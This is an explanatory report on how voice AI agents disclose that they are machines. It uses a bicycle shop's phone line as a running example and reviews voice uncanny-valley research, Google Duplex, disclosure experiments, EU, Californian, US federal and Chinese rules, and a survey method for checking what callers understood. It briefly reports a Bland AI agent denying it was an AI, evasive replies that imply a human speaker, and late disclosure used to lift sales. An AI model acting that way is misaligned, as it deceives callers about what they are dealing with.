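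Designers often worry about the uncanny valley. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until they are almost human and suddenly seem eerie. Experiments have often found this effect for faces and bodies. *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (2025) repeats the view that nearly human speech with small flaws can cause the same discomfort.

The evidence for voices is much weaker. Kühne and colleagues played 95 people short clips of IBM's Watson voice, the robot Sophia and a human speaker, and asked them "How eerie (creepy) did you find the speaker?" on a seven-point scale. They had predicted an uncanny valley, but the more human a speaker seemed, the less eerie people found it. *Robot Voices in Daily Life* describes two other small studies in which people generally liked human-sounding voices more.

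These results do not rule out an uncanny valley. Kühne and colleagues fitted a straight line to the relationship between human-likeness and eeriness, which cannot show a valley among nearly human voices. They also tested only two synthetic voices, and neither may have sounded human enough to fall into one.

Diel and Lewis (2024), in *Deviation from typical organic voices best explains a vocal uncanny valley*, tested a wider range of voices. Fifty listeners rated synthetic voices, ordinary human voices, and voices distorted or affected by illness. When the unusual voices were included, eeriness no longer fell steadily as human-likeness rose. Diel and Lewis attribute this to departures from a typical living voice, so a hoarse person might sound eerier than a smooth synthetic voice.

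Researchers have shown something like an uncanny valley for abnormal voices, but they haven't shown that a good synthetic voice becomes eerie as it approaches a human one. The best clones may already be past the eerie stage, if one exists, since listeners in the study by Lavan and colleagues could barely tell them from real people.

A mismatch between a machine's voice and everything else about it could still unsettle users. *A 'Canny' Approach to Spoken Language Interfaces* (2019) argues this from a model in which conflicting cues cause eeriness, and recommends that a device sound only as capable as its weakest ability allows. Studies that play isolated clips cannot test this idea, but the shop could do so by giving a human-like voice to one system that understands callers well and another that does not, then asking callers afterward how eerie the call felt.

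### The dispute over human-like design

In *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, Peter, Riemer and West (2025) argue that language models now often surpass people at writing persuasively and with apparent empathy, and can infer users' traits from text, but have no true empathy or social understanding. A system that combines these skills could adapt its appeal to each user, which they call "anthropomorphic seduction". They warn that when people also cannot tell such a system from a human, deception and manipulation become possible on a very large scale.

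An article for the University of Sydney argues that voice mode makes ChatGPT even more seductive, and that relying on AI companies to hold back would be unwise. It supports keeping human-like agents, which it suggests could also counter conspiracy theories or encourage charitable giving. It calls for work on design, use and regulation together.

Public Citizen, an American consumer group, goes further in *Human-Like A.I. Is Deceptive and Dangerous*, proposing that chatbots call themselves "this model" instead of "I". *Tool or Companion?* objects that the relationship is one-sided, because the user confides in a system that has nothing to risk and cannot be held accountable.

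One reply is that the amount of human-likeness should depend on the task. A language tutor may need a lively manner, while a bank's phone line may not. *Humanizing Machines* recommends measuring how strong the human-like cues are and testing them with users from different cultures. For example, "maybe" can sound polite to Americans and evasive to Koreans. This approach is sensible, but it assumes that companies want the level that is right for users rather than the level that keeps them talking longest.

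Another reply is that most of the effects are harmless. In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind agree that the effects are often benign, but warn that emotional attachment can lead to over-reliance and reduce users' privacy and autonomy. Emotional use of ChatGPT is unevenly spread, which supports both points. Most people can chat with a friendly voice and think no more about it, but a few cannot, and even a small share of a hundred million users would be a great many people.

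Concern about deception is well supported when callers don't know what they are talking to, because the latest voices can pass for human in short clips. There is much less evidence that a human-like voice is itself seductive to people who know it is a machine. Four weeks of voice use had no significant effect on loneliness or dependence compared with text. Models seemed human to the people Kadambi and colleagues studied because of their warmth and apparent understanding, which can come through in words alone.

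Making the voice more robotic may therefore be the wrong remedy for the shop. It could first change what the system says about itself, while keeping the clear voice and the longer wait when callers pause, which help them. For example, the system could replace "I looked at your brakes myself" with "The mechanic checked your brakes, and they're done", which is true and gives the caller the same information.

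## Telling users they are talking to a machine

Removing "I looked at your brakes myself" would stop the shop's system from making a false claim, but callers could still mistake a prompt, clear voice for a member of staff, even if everything it said about the brakes was true. The shop therefore needs to tell callers in some way that they are talking to a machine, and check whether they understand.

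### Google Duplex and later cases

Google Duplex, a system that phones businesses to make bookings for its users, brought the issue to public attention. At its developer conference in May 2018, Google played recordings of Duplex calling a hair salon and a restaurant. Duplex said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the people who answered gave no sign of knowing they were talking to a machine. Critics called this deceptive, and within days Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. Later versions opened by saying the call came from Google's automated booking service.

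Even people who knew about Duplex couldn't be sure whether a person or a machine was calling. Google told The New York Times in 2019 that about a quarter of Duplex calls began with a human in a call centre, and that humans stepped in on about 15% of the calls the machine started.

Some later voice agents have denied being machines. In 2024 Wired instructed a phone agent from Bland AI to tell an imaginary 14-year-old patient that it was human, and it did. In further tests the agent denied being an AI without being told to. Developers therefore need to instruct agents to answer truthfully and check that they do.

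An agent can also pass as human without denying anything, as it did with some participants in the video calls for *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*.

### Five ways to disclose

The simplest method is an opening statement. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give "This is an AI-powered assistant" as an example for telephone calls. They reject the word "assistant" alone, which could also describe a person, and statements that only name the technology, such as "this system uses LLMs".

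Callers can miss even a well-worded announcement that they are talking to a machine. Many business lines play a recorded greeting before a person picks up, so a caller might mistake the announcement for that greeting and assume the voice that follows is human. The caller might also hand the phone to someone who hasn't heard the announcement, as Okafor would by passing it to the sister whose name the repair may be under.

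Full-duplex systems that yield to interruptions can cut off their own disclosure. If the caller says "Hi, is my bike ready yet?" half a second into the announcement, the system will stop and answer, having said only "This is an". The better a system is at yielding, the more often this will happen. The shop could make the system finish the sentence, which some callers would find rude, or have it try again in its next turn: "I'm an AI system, and yes, your bike is ready."

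Repeated reminders can reach people who joined late or forgot. But a reminder every ten minutes would never play in a fourteen-second call, and people soon ignore frequent ones, a problem the European Commission calls "banner blindness". The Commission suggests reminders in longer conversations, particularly after an interruption or when the system changes its role. Tying reminders to such events seems better than repeating them at fixed intervals. The shop's system could repeat the disclosure when a new voice comes on the line, or when a caller says "You told me today!" as if talking to the person who made the promise.

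A truthful answer to "Are you a real person?" helps only callers who ask, and a caller who is fully convinced that the system is human has no reason to. Callers may also ask indirectly. If someone says "Have you worked there long?" and the system replies "I really enjoy helping our customers", the reply misleads the caller without claiming that the system is human. The Commission expects a system to disclose what it is both when people ask and when the conversation suggests that they are confused. Evaluators should therefore try indirect questions as well as the direct one.

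An advantage of a recognisably artificial voice is that callers can hear it for the whole call. But listeners in the study by Lavan and colleagues often took even generic synthetic voices for human and sometimes took real people for machines, so some of the shop's callers would presumably think a mechanic was an AI. A much more robotic voice would fool fewer people, but it might be harder to understand.

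A tone is the weakest of the five, because it means nothing to a caller who hasn't learned what it stands for. The Cyberspace Administration of China's rules on labelling AI-generated content (*人工智能生成合成内容标识办法*), which took effect in September 2025, let providers label audio with either a spoken notice or a rhythmic sound. The accompanying national standard uses the rhythm of the letters "AI" in Morse code, which few callers would recognise. The European Commission accepts tones in addition to a spoken statement, particularly for visually impaired users, but not as a replacement.

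### Experiments on disclosure

The best-known field experiment, *Machines versus Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), predates today's voice systems. It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive highly structured sales calls from either a human worker or a chatbot. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, some customers were told about the chatbot at the beginning, some later and some not at all.

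The undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When customers learned before the conversation that a machine was calling, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. This means the disclosed chatbots sold less than inexperienced workers. For every sale an inexperienced worker made, an undisclosed chatbot made 4 from the same number of calls, and a disclosed chatbot made at most 4 × 0.203 = 0.81.

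Luo and colleagues attribute the loss to customers' prejudice against machines. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its competence was the same. The loss was smaller among customers with previous experience with AI and when the disclosure came later.

Late disclosure is hard to defend, though companies may see it as a neat solution. It presumably works because customers form their opinion of the offer and the speaker before they learn that the speaker is a machine. By then, a customer who would have hung up on a machine has listened to the whole pitch.

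The fall of nearly 80% is a poor guide to what would happen at the bicycle shop today. Luo and colleagues studied unsolicited sales calls, while the shop's customers are calling because they want their bikes. People have also had several more years to get used to AI. The job applicants who chose an AI interviewer show that knowing a speaker is a machine doesn't always put people off.

Sales figures also can't show how many people missed a disclosure. The fall in purchases means many customers must have understood it. But suppose 10% of customers buy without disclosure and 2% buy with it. Those who still buy might have known they were talking to a machine and not minded, or might not have been listening when the chatbot said so.

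To find out whether disclosure corrects beliefs, researchers have to tell people at the start and question them at the end.

The delay matters because the effect of knowing may wear off. People in the experiment by Amalberti and others eventually talked to a supposed computer much as they would to a person. They might have stopped thinking of their partner as a machine, or they might have become comfortable talking to one. Their behaviour alone doesn't show which, but asking them what they believed could have.

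### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. If the bicycle shop subscribes to another company's phone agent, that company must meet the requirement, but the shop must meet it if it has an agent built and runs it under the shop's name.

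People must be told that they are talking to a machine no later than their first interaction with it. According to the European Commission, this applies to each new person, so anyone who takes over the phone should be told too. The kind of late disclosure that helped sales in 2019 would break this rule.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, which has caused some confusion about dates. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the amendment postponed the duty to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. This applied only to systems already on the market, which had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The amendment did not postpone the duty to tell callers they are talking to a machine.

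There is an exception where the use of AI would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The European Commission interprets this narrowly, limiting it to cases that leave almost no doubt. A robotic voice makes the exception more likely to apply and a human-sounding one makes it less likely. Knowing that AI phone agents exist does not mean that people recognise one when they hear it. Providers also can't rely on the exception if members of the public who may include children, elderly people or people with disabilities can reach the system, and that describes almost any shop's telephone line. (A separate exception covers some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.)

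The Commission thinks one prominent notice at the start will usually be enough, but that reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier situations, such as health advice, AI companions and complaint handling. A call that begins as a routine question and turns into a complaint might therefore need a second disclosure.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

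### The United States

Since 2019, California law has prohibited using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. The California State Assembly notes that anyone who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable. The law has no exception for obvious machines, but one is hardly necessary because the law applies only to people who intend to mislead. It covers websites and apps, so it probably does not apply to ordinary telephone calls. The California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), a bill to amend the law, stalled in committee that August.

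A second California law, SB 243, on companion chatbots, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. Its definition, quoted by the law firm O'Melveny, covers systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The law excludes bots used only for customer service, such as the bicycle shop's system.

California requires operators of companion chatbots to give a clear notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is. Operators must tell users they know to be minors even when the chatbot is obviously a machine, and must remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

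California's governor signed two more bills on this in 2026, which Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) summarises. AB 1609 requires businesses with annual revenue above $500 million to disclose when customers are dealing with a chatbot, and to provide a way on their websites to ask for a human. SB 1119 prohibits companion chatbots used by children from claiming to be human. New California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, so companies probably don't have to comply with these two yet.

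Federal rules on AI voices apply to outgoing calls. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the law that restricts robocalls. A business therefore generally needs a person's consent before calling with such a voice, and the message must identify the business at the start. The ruling does not require the business to disclose that the voice is AI, however human it sounds. The Commission proposed such a requirement in August 2024, but the proposal did not itself change the rules.

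An older California rule covers machines that dial automatically and play recordings. An "unrecorded, natural voice" must first introduce the business, explain the purpose of the call and ask whether the person agrees to hear the recording. By "natural", lawmakers presumably meant a live human. An AI voice is also unrecorded, and many listeners would call it natural, so the wording no longer separates people from machines as clearly as it did.

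### China

China's rules on human-like interactive services took effect on 15 July 2026. The law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), contains the full text. The rules apply to services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style and involve sustained emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that involve no such interaction. The rules would cover a companion that phones someone every evening but not the bicycle shop's system. The shop might still need to label its audio under the separate rules on AI-generated content.

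Providers must take effective measures to tell users that they are interacting with AI and not a person, even when this is obvious. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must give a further, conspicuous reminder that AI is generating the content.

China's final rules are weaker than the draft on repeatedly reminding users that they are talking to AI. Scientific American's *China's Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone* describes a proposal to tell people that they were using AI when they logged in and again every two hours. The final version still requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, but only about the time spent, so a user could hear "You've been talking for two hours" without being told again that the other speaker is a machine.

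| Rule | Who must disclose | When | Exception for obvious machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of AI systems that interact with people | By each person's first interaction | Yes, but very narrow |
| California bot law | People who use bots online to sell or to influence votes | No set moment, but disclosure protects them from liability | None, but the law requires an intent to mislead |
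| California companion chatbot law | Operators of companion chatbots | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | Yes for adults, no for known minors |
| US federal rules on artificial voices | Businesses that place the calls | Must identify the business at the start, but need not mention AI | Not applicable |
| China's rules on human-like services | Providers of services with sustained emotional interaction | No set moment, with a further reminder if the user seems dependent | No |

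### Testing whether callers understood

A system's log can show that it played an announcement. To find out what callers believed, the shop has to ask them, straight after the call and before telling them the truth:

1. **What were you talking to?** The caller chooses from "certainly a person", "probably a person", "no idea", "probably a machine" and "certainly a machine".
2. **When did you first think so, and why?** The answer separates callers who learned it from the announcement from those who worked it out from a strange reply.
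3. **Did you hear an announcement, and what did it say?** This question comes last because it gives the answer away.

Some of the calls should be ones that staff answered. The first question makes people suspicious, and a caller who would say "machine" no matter who answered may not have understood the disclosure. If 15% of people who spoke to a mechanic say "machine", suspicion alone could account for roughly 15 percentage points of the system's score.

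To account for how sure callers are, the shop can convert the five answers into probabilities that the speaker was a machine: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. When the speaker was a machine, the penalty for an answer of *p* is (1 − *p*)². A caller who is certain it was a machine gets 0, one with no idea gets 0.25, and one who is certain it was a person gets 1. Confident mistakes therefore get the largest penalty, which is sensible because a caller who is unsure can at least ask whether they are talking to a machine.

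Suppose the shop tests two systems that differ only in their disclosures. System A says at the start of the call that it is a machine. System B does too, and repeats it when a new person comes on the line. The invented results below are for 100 people in each group.

| System and group | Announcement in call log | Certainly machine | Probably machine | No idea | Probably person | Certainly person | Average penalty |
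|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, on the line from the start | 98% | 70 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.10 |
| A, joined partway | 98% | 30 | 22 | 14 | 13 | 21 | 0.33 |
| B, on the line from the start | 98% | 74 | 14 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.07 |
| B, joined partway | 98% | 62 | 19 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 0.12 |

The log is identical in all four rows, but only 52% of the people who joined system A's calls partway thought they had spoken to a machine, compared with 81% for system B. The 95% intervals are about 42% to 62% and 72% to 88%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. System A's average penalty for this group is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have received if they had all answered "no idea".

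An overall average would hide most of this difference. If one person in ten joins partway, 81% of system A's callers and 87% of system B's get the right answer, a gap of about 6 points instead of 29. For the same reason, the shop should report results separately for other groups, such as older callers, people calling in a second language and people who have never used a voice AI.

Sixteen of system A's 100 callers did not think they had spoken to a machine, even though they were on the line from the start. They may have talked over the announcement, been standing in a noisy street, or taken it for a recording and waited for a human to pick up, and the log would look the same in each case.

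A correct answer doesn't prove that the announcement worked, either. Suppose that 84 callers answer correctly, and 60 of them say they knew from the announcement, while the other 24 mention the voice or an odd reply. Some of the 60 might have worked it out without being told. To measure what the announcement adds, the shop could compare callers who hear it with callers who don't. It shouldn't do this by switching off disclosure for some of its real customers in the EU, because the AI Act's exemption for research before a product launch doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. It could run the comparison in a laboratory before the launch, with volunteers who learn the truth afterwards.
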